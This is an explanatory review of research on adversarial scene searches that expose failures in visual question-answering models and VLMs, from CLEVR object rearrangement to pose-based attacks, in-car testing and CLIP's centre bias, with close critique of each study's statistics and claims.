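The size of a mini-game decides how general the adversary has to be. With a single question, it would resemble an attack tailored to one image. With the full dataset, it would need one policy that worked everywhere, like the "universal" pixel patterns that cause errors on many images at once. The results show how quickly the adversary's success declines between these extremes:

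| Model | Accuracy on CLEVR | 10 questions | 100 questions | 1,000 questions | Worst 10-question game, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 72.1% | 61.9% | 66.1% | 70.2% | 80% → 28% |
| FiLM | 96.2% | 84.0% | 89.1% | 93.8% | 100% → 48% |
| RN | 93.2% | 80.5% | 85.5% | 90.5% | 100% → 47% |
| IEP | 96.9% | 84.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 100% → 48% |
| TbD | 99.1% | 94.0% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 100% → 69% |
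| MDETR | 99.7% | 93.7% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 100% → 60% |
| Scene-graph transformer | 96.8% | 89.3% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 100% → 77% |

(The main table in the paper gives FiLM's 83.98% as 83.9%.)

With ten questions, the average relative drop ranges from 5.1% for TbD to 14.2% for SAN. With 1,000 questions, it ranges from 1.1% to 2.8%. MDETR's worst mini-game also becomes much less severe as the set grows, with accuracy falling from 100% to 86.4% for 100 questions and from 99.5% to 94.5% for 1,000.

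The decline occurs because a larger set is a harder learning problem, so the adversary misses more of the bad layouts that exist. Questions in larger sets are no safer, since all the sets are random draws from the same dataset and on average the same share of questions should have at least one bad layout. Even the ten-question result is a lower bound on that share, because a better search could find more.

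A single pass through ten questions can only give an accuracy that is a multiple of 10%, but an appendix lists FiLM's accuracy in its worst game as 48.10% and MDETR's as 59.82%. The first number is exactly 50% of FiLM's accuracy on the whole dataset, and the second is exactly 60% of MDETR's. The other five models follow the same pattern. Mouselinos and colleagues most likely measured the share of correct answers that the adversary changed, then reduced the whole-dataset accuracy by that share. If so, FiLM lost five answers out of ten in its worst game and MDETR lost four.

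### A weaker adversary, and the questions most at risk

Mouselinos and colleagues trained a second adversary that takes the image as input instead of the scene graph. It was much weaker. In ten-question games, it lowered FiLM's average accuracy only to 93.6% and did not lower the average for TbD or MDETR. The researchers suggest that the scene graph is a clearer input, and that networks trained on pixels may overlook the same details, which would make it hard for an image-based adversary to exploit what the tested models miss.

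A model that withstands one adversarial search may still fail under another. If the team had built only the pixel-based adversary, MDETR would have appeared to have no weakness in ten-question games, but the stronger adversary lowered its accuracy by six points.

Questions about counting and existence ("Are there any...?") were the most vulnerable. Mouselinos and colleagues attribute this to the number of reasoning steps such questions often require, since each step is another chance for an error. But the question about tiny matte cylinders only requires the model to filter objects by size, material and shape and count them, without relating them to each other. Another explanation is that overlooking one cylinder or including one extra object makes a count wrong, even if the model handles the rest of the scene correctly.

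The other two TbD examples in the thesis are existence questions. One is whether anything else has the same material as the big yellow ball, and the other is whether there is a big brown object of the same shape as the green thing. TbD's answer to both changed from "yes" to "no". The correct answers don't depend on any spatial relation either, so a borderline "left" or "behind" cannot explain the errors.

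### How rare the bad layouts are

Mouselinos and colleagues propose a simple estimate of how rare a failure is for one question. If $F$ rearrangements cause an error in a scene with $N$ objects, then

$$\text{Rarity}=\frac{F}{49^N}.$$

With three objects and one known failure, this is $1/117{,}649$, or 0.00085%. They convert it to 99.9915% robustness, but the correct figure is 99.99915%.

The formula is likely to underestimate how common failures are. $F$ should include every rearrangement that causes an error, but the adversary finds only some of them. The denominator also includes layouts that break the placement rules, as Mouselinos and colleagues acknowledge. If only a tenth of the 117,649 layouts were valid, one failure would be 0.0085% of the valid layouts. With twenty failures instead of one, the share would be 0.17%, 200 times the original estimate.

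Their random search, with up to 5,000 tries per question, avoids both problems because it samples valid layouts directly. It could also place objects anywhere on the floor instead of only on the grid. The relative drops in accuracy were:

| Model | Adversary | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 14.2% | 0.7% |
| FiLM | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| RN | 13.6% | 0.5% |
| IEP | 13.0% | 0.2% |
| TbD | 5.1% | 0% |
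| MDETR | 6.0% | 0% |
| Scene-graph transformer | 7.7% | 0.3% |

The two columns cover different questions. The adversary's figures are averages over all the ten-question games, whereas the random search used a single ten-question game on which the adversary had already succeeded. The adversary's drop on that game was probably larger than its average, so the real gap may be wider than the table shows.

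One lost answer out of ten is a drop of 10%, so the 0.7% drop under random rearrangement must be an average over repeated runs or over many layouts. The paper does not specify which. Either way, random rearrangement seldom caused an error, even on questions with a known bad layout.

### Errors of sight and errors of reasoning

When a model answers a question about a rearranged scene incorrectly, it may have misperceived the objects, or perceived them correctly but reasoned incorrectly. Mouselinos and colleagues tried to separate these causes because their claim is about reasoning.

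The human test checked whether the rearranged scenes had become confusing for everyone. Participants recognised an unchanged answer in 91% of cases and a changed one in 95%. The paper describes the 20 examples in two different ways. According to the text, half of the rearrangements had fooled models and half had not. According to the figure caption, half had fooled models while preserving the answer, and the other half changed the answer. The caption fits the two percentages better. At least some questions required several steps. In one, participants had to find a red ball, then a brown object behind it, then a cube to the left of that object, and give the cube's size.

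People answered 9% of the unchanged cases incorrectly, close to their 7.4% error rate on ordinary CLEVR questions. This suggests that people find the adversary's scenes about as clear as other scenes, although Mouselinos and colleagues do not claim that their small experiment establishes how robust people are.

The detector check used Slot Attention, a network that divides a picture into separate objects, together with a classifier for colour, size, material and shape. In one published pair, it identified the same red, cyan, green and grey objects before and after the move. The reported outputs list the objects' attributes but not their positions, so the check shows that the objects were still recognisable, but not that a tested model located them correctly. A model can recognise a cube but misjudge whether it is left of a sphere. Slot Attention is also a different network from FiLM and TbD,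 so its success is only indirect evidence of what they detected.

The team also looked inside four of the models on a few examples:

- In SAN, the attention maps for the original scenes still showed the steps from one object to the next. In the rearranged scenes, the final attention settled on a single object.
- FiLM responded strongly to several irrelevant objects in one example, and seemed to include a purple cube among the spheres in another. Mouselinos and colleagues could not tell whether the fault lay in vision or in reasoning.
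- TbD produced the same program before and after the move, as it must, because it derives the program from the question alone. Its attention maps also matched until the last step. There, the attention spread to a grey cube that had no bearing on the answer in one example. In the other, it peaked near the big yellow ball, although the question asked about *other* objects.
- MDETR classified all the objects correctly and still answered wrongly. Mouselinos and colleagues found no pattern in its errors and concluded that they probably arose in the reasoning steps.

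TbD is the most informative of these cases because each of its attention maps corresponds to a named step, and the error appears at a step where the model should have excluded an object. But the evidence is a couple of hand-picked examples per model. Attention maps show which regions a network weighted heavily, and changes in those weights may accompany an error without causing it.

The scene-graph transformer provides better evidence because its input contains every object's exact position, colour, size, material and shape, so it cannot make perception errors. The adversary still reduced its accuracy from 96.8% to 89.3% in ten-question games, mostly by placing objects close together. Some of the failures in this study must therefore come from how a network processes a correct description of the scene. The transformer's relative drop was smaller than FiLM's, RN's or IEP's, which is compatible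 with perception errors adding to the problem in those models. However, its drop was slightly larger than TbD's and MDETR's, so perfect information did not make it the most robust of the seven models.

### From a failure to a lack of reasoning

Mouselinos and colleagues write that their results "put in doubt whether data-driven approaches can do reasoning" without exploiting biases in the dataset. The argument is roughly that a system that reasons about a scene will give the same answer after any rearrangement that leaves the correct answer unchanged, and that this system does not reason because the adversary finds such rearrangements that change its answer.

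The argument is valid only if reasoning requires perfect consistency, a standard that people would also fail. A weaker and more plausible requirement is that a system that reasons should rarely make mistakes on clear scenes. The rarity of the failures then matters a great deal, and the random search suggests that the better models meet this requirement. Mouselinos and colleagues partly concede this when they discuss the random search, saying that the models seem statistically robust but still have weaknesses that an adversary can exploit.

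The rarity of the failures also matters for the comparison with Clever Hans. The thesis gives the example of a model that relies too heavily on a left-right cue, so that moving an object slightly to the right often changes its answer. Random layouts routinely move objects to the right, so if such a crude cue had produced most of the correct answers, the random search would have found errors easily. It found none against TbD and MDETR. The random search could still have missed a subtler shortcut that gave the correct answer in nearly all CLEVR layouts. The failures also fit Madan and colleagues' explanation for errors after small camera movements, in which a model places the boundary between two answers slightly wrong and is correct almost everywhere else.

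Each adversary was trained and scored on the same questions. The failures it found are real even if it memorised those questions, which would be a serious flaw in most of machine learning, because here the adversary is only a search tool. But they don't show that it discovered a general weakness of, say, FiLM. That would require testing a trained adversary on new questions, and Mouselinos and colleagues report no such test. They describe a universal adversary for the whole dataset as a possible future project. The small drops with 1,000 questions suggest that general tricks for rearranging scenes are either uncommon or hard to learn.

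The choice of baseline could also have distorted the averages. According to the paper, the drop is the difference between accuracy on the whole dataset and accuracy in the mini-games after rearrangement. If a mini-game happened to contain hard questions, the model would have scored below its dataset average before any object moved, and the drop would include that shortfall. This hardly matters for MDETR, since a model with 99.7% accuracy gets all of ten random questions right 97% of the time. SAN's accuracy on ten questions would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, or nearly 3 points for an average over thirty independent sets.

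However, the published averages show the same arithmetic pattern as the worst-game figures. For example, FiLM's 83.98% is 96.2% reduced by a relative 12.7%. This suggests that the team calculated the drops from answers that changed within the mini-games, and used the whole-dataset figure only to convert those drops into accuracies. If so, hard questions did not inflate the drops, but the accuracies in the table were derived rather than measured directly.

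The worst games should be interpreted more cautiously than the averages because the team selected them for being bad. Suppose the adversary had an independent 6% chance of changing each of MDETR's answers. In a typical ten-question game, it would change at most one answer. But in the worst of thirty such games, it would almost always change at least two, and it would change three or more about 43% of the time. A worst result of 80% or 70% would therefore be unremarkable. The actual result of about 60% would occur by luck only about 6% of the time, so some question sets or training runs probably suited the adversary better than others.

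The 2022 paper fairly compares each worst game with the model's accuracy on the same questions before the adversary moved anything. In the thesis, Mouselinos instead compares accuracy on the whole dataset with accuracy on ten selected questions, writing that FiLM's accuracy "plummeted from 96.2% to 48.0%" and reporting that MDETR's fell from 99.7% to 60.0%. Both models started at 100% on those ten questions, so FiLM lost about five correct answers and MDETR about four.

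The same mixture underlies the thesis's claim that all the models fell well below the human score of 92.6%, which would invalidate reports of superhuman performance. They did fall well below it in their worst games, but TbD (94.0%) and MDETR (93.7%) stayed above it on average over the ten-question games, and only SAN and RN were below it in the 1,000-question games. The human score is an average over ordinary scenes, and nobody searched for the layouts on which people do worst, so the thesis compares the models' worst cases with people's average.

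Mouselinos and colleagues tested whether the average drop was greater than zero, and they report small p-values for almost every combination of model and mini-game size. These tests add little evidence, because they measure the drop by counting correct answers that changed, and a count cannot be negative. A single success by the adversary makes the average greater than zero, so no statistical test is needed to show it.

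It also takes very little to pass the test. If $k$ out of $n$ runs show the same drop and the others show none, the test statistic is

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{k(n-1)}{n-k}}.$$

With three successes in thirty runs, $t\approx1.8$, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The size of the drop cancels out of $t$, so the result is the same whether each of the three runs lost half of its answers or one in a thousand.

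The pixel-based adversary sometimes failed even this lenient test. Mouselinos and colleagues mention two unconvincing cases, the ten-question games against TbD and MDETR. It also missed the usual 5% threshold against FiLM, RN and IEP with ten questions and against TbD with 100, so it failed in six of the 21 combinations. The adversary that takes scene graphs as input passed in all 21.

The study most convincingly shows that a model can have near-perfect accuracy on random scenes and still make errors on scenes that look equally ordinary. This also holds for the scene-graph transformer, which has perfect information about the objects. The study does not show whether current VLMs have similar weaknesses. Mouselinos recommends using such black-box tests on modern VLMs in the 2025 thesis, but its chapter on rearranged scenes covers only the CLEVR models from the original study.

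## Other searches for scenes that make a model fail

The CLEVR adversary is one version of a general procedure. Researchers have used other versions to vary lighting, camera angles, the pose of an object in a photograph and the contents of a car. All of them repeat four steps:

1. Choose settings $s$ for the scene, such as the position of each object or the brightness of each lamp.
2. Turn the settings into a picture $r(s)$ with a renderer or an image generator.
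3. Show the picture to the model $f$ and measure the error $L$ of its output against the correct answer $a(s)$.
4. Use the errors found so far to choose the next settings.

The goal is to find

$$s^*=\arg\max_{s\in S}L\big(f(r(s)),\,a(s)\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of settings the tester allows. The choice of $S$ limits what a search can find. If it may only move lamps and cameras, it cannot find a weakness to rearranged objects, however many pictures it tries.

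### Changing a scene through its renderer

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, attacked IEP, the CLEVR model that translates questions into programs. They took 100 test images for which IEP answered every question correctly, and searched for changes to the physical scene that would make it answer incorrectly while barely altering the image.

One experiment used a differentiable renderer, which lets a program calculate how a small change in each physical parameter would affect the model's output. The experiment changed the surface normals (the direction each visible point of a surface faces), the light from each direction, and the material, but did not move any objects. Changing all three together caused an error in 90.7% of cases, compared with 96.3% for changing pixels directly. Changing only the surface normals caused an error in 83.7% of cases,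 only the light in 48.7%, and only the material in 8.3%.

The high success rate for surface normals is less impressive than it looks, because the attack can tilt the surface at each point in the picture independently, which is almost as flexible as editing pixels. A change in light or material affects many pixels at once and is much harder to exploit.

For the other experiment they used Blender, which cannot supply gradients but can move objects. The search could change the colour, position and rotation of each object and the brightness and position of three lamps. To estimate the effect of one parameter $x_d$, the program rendered the scene with a slightly higher and a slightly lower value and compared the errors:

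$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_d}\approx\frac{L(x_d+\delta)-L(x_d-\delta)}{2\delta}.$$

Objects did move this time, but only slightly, because the objective penalised differences between the old and new pictures. Within 500 steps the search succeeded on 22 of the 100 images, while a pixel attack succeeded on 66. In many of the 22, the main change was to the colour of the object in the question, so 22% is not a success rate for moving objects. Zeng and colleagues inspected the pictures and concluded that the correct answers had not changed.

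Zeng and colleagues also attacked object classifiers in Blender, trying the changes separately and together. For one picture, rotating the object had little effect by itself, but adding the rotation to a colour change caused a 26% drop. A test that varies one factor at a time would miss this combination.

### Searching every view of an object

In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020) searched the whole range of lighting and camera settings for each object, whereas an attack that makes small changes to one picture can only find nearby failures. They listed 12 factors: the sun's three angles and brightness; a lamp's brightness, distance and direction; and the camera's distance, direction and tilt. They fixed the sun's three angles at random values and searched the other nine factors. The scene contained a single object, so its layout never changed.

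The models were AlexNet and ResNet34, two image classifiers that Shu and colleagues trained on rendered objects from 55 categories. For each category they picked the object that the classifier recognised most confidently, then tried to make it fail with two search methods:

- **Reinforcement learning.** A recurrent network picks a value for each factor in turn, from 100 options. Its reward is the size of the classifier's error.
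- **Bayesian optimisation.** A statistical model predicts the error for untried settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next trial uses the settings with the highest sum of predicted error and a bonus for uncertainty.

The classifiers' average probability for the correct category fell as follows:

| Classifier and search | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
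| AlexNet, reinforcement learning | 64% | 66% | 19% | 2% |
| AlexNet, Bayesian optimisation | 60% | 44% | 30% | 25% |
| ResNet34, reinforcement learning | 69% | 69% | 39% | 13% |
| ResNet34, Bayesian optimisation | 64% | 55% | 48% | 46% |

Bayesian optimisation made faster progress at first, but reinforcement learning eventually found worse failures. However, the reinforcement learner worked in batches of 32, so if one step means one batch, it had used 16,000 pictures per object by step 500, compared with about 500 for Bayesian optimisation.

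Shu and colleagues also tested whether the search could find a weakness they had planted. They trained a ResNet34 only on pictures taken from within 30 degrees of eye level, then used reinforcement learning to search all angles for failures. For a can, the failures fell into two large groups, views from above and views from below, which were the views missing from training. Most searches lack a check like this because nobody knows in advance where the model's weaknesses are.

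Some of the other failures may come from unfair tests. Barrels and bowls were among the easiest categories to attack because they look very similar from below. A person might not be able to tell them apart from that angle either.

### Moving an object in a photograph

A renderer needs a 3D model of everything in the scene, which is rarely available for an ordinary photograph. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, avoided this requirement by reconstructing one object from a single photo. Their system, AdvDreamer, makes each new picture in three stages:

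1. It cuts the main object out of the photo and uses an image generator to fill the hole in the background.
2. A reconstruction network estimates the object's full 3D shape from the one side that is visible. The program then rotates, shifts and resizes the result.
3. Another image generator puts the object back into the background and adds shadows and overlaps.

Six numbers, written $\Theta$, describe the change: three rotation angles, two shifts and a scale. Ruan and colleagues limit the range of these numbers so that people can still recognise the object.

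When they searched for the $\Theta$ that caused the largest errors, they often got distorted or physically impossible pictures. They therefore trained a naturalness model to predict separate scores for visual realism and physical plausibility. They trained it on 120,000 generated pictures that GPT-4o had rated on a five-point scale and volunteers had checked.

The search looks for a distribution $q$ of changes that are both hard to recognise and natural:

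$$\max_q\ \mathbb E_{\Theta\sim q}\Big[-\log p(y\mid X_\Theta)+\tfrac12\big(R(X_\Theta)+P(X_\Theta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $X_\Theta$ is the new picture, $y$ is the correct label, and $R$ and $P$ are the scores for realism and plausibility. (The paper prints a minus sign before the two scores, which would reward unnatural pictures. This is presumably a slip, since the pictures became more natural.)

The probability $p(y\mid X_\Theta)$ comes from an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and words into lists of numbers. AdvDreamer compares the encoded picture with an encoded phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog", and converts the similarities into probabilities. The search never asks the VLM a question. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose encoders are not public, Ruan and colleagues searched with OpenAI's older CLIP encoder and then tested the resulting pictures on the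 GPT models.

In each round, the program draws a batch of changes from $q$, selects the ten with the largest recognition error, and keeps the five most natural. It then shifts $q$ towards these five. The attacks stopped improving after about 15 rounds.

Ruan and colleagues tested seven VLMs on questions about 300 photographs from VQAv2, a standard dataset. They also tried random changes of pose, which show how much the search adds. The figures are accuracy in percent:

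| Model | Original photo | Random change | Average over $q$ | Centre of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 56.3 | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.6 | 51.7 | 43.4 | 42.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | 71.2 | 54.3 | 53.0 | 46.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 68.6 | 56.3 | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| Otter (7B) | 53.9 | 49.7 | 44.9 | 42.0 |
| BLIP-2 (3.4B) | 53.4 | 34.0 | 31.7 | 28.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 51.3 | 43.7 | 41.0 | 34.3 |

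GPT-4o's score fell by 25 points in the worst column, but random changes alone lowered it by 19. For five of the seven models, random changes accounted for about two-thirds or more of the full drop. The search added much more when the task was to name the object. OpenCLIP's smallest version fell from 98.0% to 62.6% with random changes and to 18.0% at the centre of $q$. This makes sense, since the search was designed to make labels unrecognisable, and the answer to a question about a photo may not depend on the label.

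The models' captions also got worse. GPT-4 scored them for accuracy, confidence and coherence. The paper describes the drop in scores as nearly 50%, but the largest drop in its results is 41%, for GPT-4o on one of the two caption datasets.

It is hard to tell how much of the drop from random changes is due to the new pose, because every altered picture also contains a reconstructed object, including surfaces that the original photo never showed. Reconstructing the object and putting it back in its original pose would be a good control. The naturalness model helped, but GPT-4o still rated the pictures in the classification test at only 2.5 for realism and 2.6 for plausibility (up from 1.6 and 1.4 without it). VQAv2 also has no program to recompute the answers to its questions. Rotating a dog may change the answer to "Which way is the dog facing?", and the limits on $\Theta$ do not prevent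 this.

The physical experiment is better evidence that pose itself matters. Ruan and colleagues used AdvDreamer to find poses that cause errors for 12 household and traffic objects, then filmed the real objects in those poses, which gave 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP recognised all 12 objects in their natural poses, none in the generated pictures, and 51.3% in the filmed frames. LLaVA-1.5's multiple-choice accuracy fell from 83.3% to 25.0% in the generated pictures and 33.6% in the filmed frames. Real objects in these poses therefore cause many errors, but OpenCLIP's drop in accuracy was only about half as large in the filmed frames as in the generated pictures. The sample is also small, since all the frames show the same 12 objects.

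The team collected 215 difficult pictures, some generated and some physical, into a benchmark called MM3DTBench. Most of the 13 VLMs they tested scored below 50%, with Claude 3 at 30.0%. Because the pictures were chosen for being difficult, these scores are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary photographs. All 13 models also date from 2024 or earlier.

### Searching for failures inside a car

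Carmakers are considering VLMs to monitor car interiors, for example to detect an unfastened seat belt. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) tested GPT-5-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash, the small open model MoonDream2 and two prototypes from BMW, where both authors work. Each model had to report 12 facts about a rendered scene, including whether there was a suitcase, where it was, and which way the child seat faced.

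The search could change:

- the driver's sex, expression, height, weight, shirt colour, seat belt and phone position
- the child seat, its direction, and whether a child was in it
- the suitcase, its colour, angle and location (front passenger seat or back)
- a second phone, a cola bottle and a can
- the lighting inside and outside the car

Even without counting the suitcase's angle, these settings allow roughly three million combinations. Many changes alter the correct answers, so the program takes the answer key from each new scene's settings. It therefore searches for wrong answers of any kind, and its failure rates do not measure sensitivity to layout alone.

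Sorokin and Friedl used a genetic algorithm that starts with random scenes and keeps those that produce the worst answers, favoring scenes unlike the earlier ones. It then makes new scenes by changing single settings or combining the settings of two scenes.

They scored each scene by adding up the weights of the correct answers. Eight facts, most of them related to safety, had a weight of 0.1 each, and four minor ones (the driver's sex and expression, the bottle and the can) had 0.05 each. Under the strict rule, one wrong answer made the scene a failure. Under a looser rule, a scene failed only if its score fell to 0.8, which takes two wrong answers about the facts weighted 0.1 or other errors with the same total weight.

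| Model | Strict: search | Strict: random | Looser: search | Looser: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 88.2% | 71.7% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 60.0% | 38.2% | 15.2% | 1.5% |
| MoonDream2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, lighter version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

The paper's headline claim of a tenfold higher failure rate applies to Gemini-2.5-Flash under the looser rule. Under the strict rule, its failure rate was only 1.6 times as high. Search helps most when failures are rare, as in the CLEVR study, where random rearrangement found almost none. In this paper, a single wrong answer was common even in random scenes, partly because the model had 12 chances per scene to give one. If errors were independent, Gemini's 38.2% failure rate would mean that about 4% of its answers were wrong.

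The search found more failures on these questions than random sampling did, but hardly any new kinds. When Sorokin and Friedl grouped the failing pictures by similarity, random sampling had also found failures in at least 95% of the groups for every model.

Gemini and the BMW prototypes most often got the direction of the child seat wrong, which accounted for up to 45% of the errors. Missing or misreported suitcases made up 23.5% of the errors in the search. GPT-5-Chat most often mistook a happy driver for a serious one (43% of its errors in the search), and its second most common error was the direction of the child seat (27%). So some of the most common errors, though not GPT-5-Chat's top one, concerned layout.

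In a second test, the three general-purpose VLMs wrote captions, which were compared with a template. This scoring is less reliable. For example, one published caption is counted as a failure for omitting the seat belt, although it describes the driver as "buckled into the driver's seat".

To check whether the results held outside the renderer, the researchers rebuilt 53 scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby. The lighter BMW prototype was right on both versions or wrong on both for 89% of the facts. A model that is usually right would get a high percentage here even if its errors in the two versions were unrelated, so the share of rendered errors that recurred in the real car would be more informative. Disagreements often involved luggage partly hidden by the front seats, or a black belt on a black shirt.

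Sorokin and Friedl also tried using image generators such as Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1 to make the rendered scenes more realistic. In preliminary tests, the generators sometimes moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera. Such changes can make the answer key wrong, which is a risk for any search that uses an image generator to edit its scenes.

### Access, cost and realism

These searches differ in what they need from the model and how much work they take:

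| Search | What may vary | Needed from the model | Effort | Limits on unrealistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR attack in Blender | Objects' colour, position and rotation; lamps | Probability of the correct answer | Up to 500 steps per image, with two renders for each parameter tried | Penalty for changing the picture |
| Adversarial Examiner | Sun's brightness, lamp, camera | Probability of the correct category | Up to 500 steps per object | Fixed range for each factor |
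| AdvDreamer | One object's rotation, position and size | Image and text encodings | 15 rounds of at least ten pictures, about 17 minutes per photo on one graphics card | Fixed ranges and a naturalness score |
| Car interiors | People, objects and lighting | Answers only | About 490 to 610 scenes per run (290 for MoonDream2) | Rules against impossible combinations |

Only the car search is strictly a black-box test. Its weighted score also gives the algorithm more guidance than a single right or wrong answer would, because a scene with two errors ranks below a scene with one.

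### A failing scene and a failing region

Finding one scene that makes a model fail does not show how wide a range of similar scenes would also make it fail. Suppose a model fails when a cup stands 30 cm from the edge of a table. People will often put the cup in the failing range by accident if the model fails at every distance from 20 to 40 cm, but almost never if it fails only between 29.9 and 30.1 cm. A search that stops at the first failure gives the same result in both cases.

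AdvDreamer learns a distribution of changes. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 18.0% at the centre of the distribution but averaged 54.0% across samples from it, so many changes near the worst one were harmless.

*PoseExaminer* (Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2023) explicitly maps the regions where a model fails. It tests models that estimate a person's 3D pose from a picture, not VLMs, but its method could be adapted to object positions. First, 320 search agents look for poses that cause an average joint error above 90 mm, and a term in the objective keeps the agents apart so that they find different failures. Each agent then tries to widen the range of every joint angle around its failing pose. It samples poses just beyond the current limit and moves the limit outwards only if every sample is physically possible and still causes an error above 90 mm.

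The result is a box in a space of 63 joint angles. Liu and colleagues checked the boxes by drawing 200 new poses per agent from them. For the four models they tested, only 0.4% to 1.3% of these poses fell below the error threshold, so almost all the poses in the boxes were failures. Even for PARE, the most robust model, 75.3% of the agents found a failing pose. The average distance between the lower and upper limits of its boxes was 3.9 radians, compared with 8.5 for HMR, the least robust.

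These regions seem to reflect real weaknesses. When Liu and colleagues retrained PARE with some poses from its failing regions, its average error on a set of real photographs fell from 81.8 to 77.5 mm. Adding the same number of random poses reduced it only to 79.8 mm.

Even a region that covers a wide range of every coordinate can be unlikely to contain a random layout. In a scene with ten objects and two coordinates each, a box that spans half the range of every coordinate contains $0.5^{20}$ of the space, or about one layout in a million.

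### What current simulators allow

Much of the work in these studies went into building the scenes. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that makes this easier. It runs on the game engine Unreal Engine 5 and lets researchers add, move or remove objects in detailed indoor and outdoor scenes with short Python commands. Annotated rules mark where people can walk and vehicles can drive, so that new layouts suit the scene. The simulator can also produce deliberately difficult scenes, with heavy occlusion or many objects of the same category close together.

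For layout tests, its most useful output is probably the exact share of each object that is hidden behind others or outside the picture, which a validity check could use directly.

A language model can also arrange the scene. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 furnish empty rooms from written instructions, look at the result from several cameras and correct mistakes such as a vase floating in midair. Some layouts still had colliding objects or were physically implausible, so anyone building a test this way would need to check that the layouts are valid.

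Ma and colleagues' demonstration of adversarial search is much more limited than the simulator. The search moves only the camera around an object, and it tests Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects but does not answer questions. They show examples of bad outlines but give no failure rate.

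## Where an object stands and what surrounds it

An adversarial search often changes many things about a scene at once, so finding a layout that makes a model fail doesn't show which change caused the error. Researchers can find out by changing only one thing, such as where an object stands or what surrounds it, and comparing the model's answers before and after.

### One object in 81 places

Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025), in *CIVET*, placed one flat object at a time in each cell of a 9 by 9 grid. They used four shapes, six colours and three finishes (matte, glossy or neither), which makes 72 objects and 5,832 pictures. For each picture, they asked models to choose the object's shape, colour, finish or position from a list. Moving the object doesn't change its shape, colour or finish, so accuracy on those three questions should be the same in every cell.

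In June 2025 they published results for four small VLMs and for CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a phrase fits a picture. LLaVA-NeXT and Molmo use CLIP's image encoder. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Their average accuracy over the whole grid was, in percent:

| Question | Random guessing | CLIP | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Molmo-O 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
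| Shape | 25 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Colour | 17 | 95 | 88 | 76 | 98 | 99 |
| Sheen | 50 | 49 | 50 | 64 | 59 | 60 |
| Position | 11 | 14 | 42 | 47 | 62 | 61 |

Accuracy differed between the cells that make up these averages. LLaVA-NeXT 13B identified 83% and 90% of shapes in the two top corners, but 100% in almost every lower cell. The 7B version was also weakest in the top corners. Molmo made almost no shape errors outside the top right cell, which was also its worst for colour. Qwen2-VL's weakest cells for colour were mostly in the bottom row. Since different models fail in different places, the cause is probably how each model was built or trained rather than the pictures.

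Some of the variation between cells could be chance. Each cell has 72 pictures, so 83% on shape means 12 errors, compared with about two in an average cell, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The sheen results for LLaVA-NeXT 13B are less clear. Its accuracy ranged from 45% to 81%, but only the matte and glossy objects seem to count towards this score, which leaves 48 pictures per cell. If the model were right 64% of the time everywhere, the best and worst of 81 cells would still score about 81% and 47%. The better evidence that position affects accuracy is that the high-scoring cells lie near the centre and the low-scoring ones towards the corners.

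The answer key for the position questions is debatable. Rizzoli and colleagues divided the grid into nine equal sections, from "top left" to "bottom right", and counted any other answer as wrong. When they showed online workers a yellow star in each of the 81 cells, the workers agreed with the key only 73% of the time. Most workers divided the picture into three equal bands from top to bottom, but from left to right they used "center" only for the middle one of the nine columns. Someone who did this consistently would disagree with the key in two columns and score 78%, so word choice explains most of the human errors. It may also explain some of the models' errors, since Molmo used a similarly narrow centre, and both Molmo and Qwen2-VL rarely confused left with right or top with bottom.

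Rizzoli and colleagues also tested cut-out photographs of a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant, and here size had a large effect. On the largest images, halving the animal's width and height lowered LLaVA-NeXT 7B's accuracy at naming it by 47 percentage points, and Qwen2-VL's by 9. A test of position's effect therefore has to hold size fixed.

### Centre bias in CLIP

Chew, Huang and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* that 17 CLIP-type models are worse at recognising objects away from the centre of a picture. They began with 418 photographs from What'sUp, an existing dataset in which a small object is on, under or beside a table or chair. The models had to choose whether each photograph showed the small object, the furniture, both (the correct answer) or something else. The researchers counted the 105 photographs with the object on the furniture as centred and the other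 313 as off-centre.

Every model did worse on the off-centre photographs. The gap ranged from 17.5 points for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 (94.2% against 76.7%) to 56 points for a high-resolution version of EVA02 (89.5% against 33.5%). Position may not explain the whole gap, because moving a dog from a tabletop to the floor can also change its apparent size, its lighting and how much of it the table hides.

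Chew and colleagues therefore made a second set of images, called GRID, in which only the position changes. They pasted small pictures of food, clothes, animals and vehicles onto textured backgrounds. Each picture appears at the same size in two places, once in the central cell of a 7 by 7 grid and once at a random place in the outer ring.

With the smallest objects in GRID, four CLIP models averaged 25.5% accuracy when the object was in the centre and 22.1% when it was in the outer ring. The same models had an average gap of 36 points on What'sUp, so most of that gap probably comes from something other than position. The 3.4-point gap on GRID still matters because these tiny objects were hard to recognise anywhere. If the models chose among ten classes, guessing would give 10%, and moving the object outwards would have removed about a fifth of their advantage over guessing.

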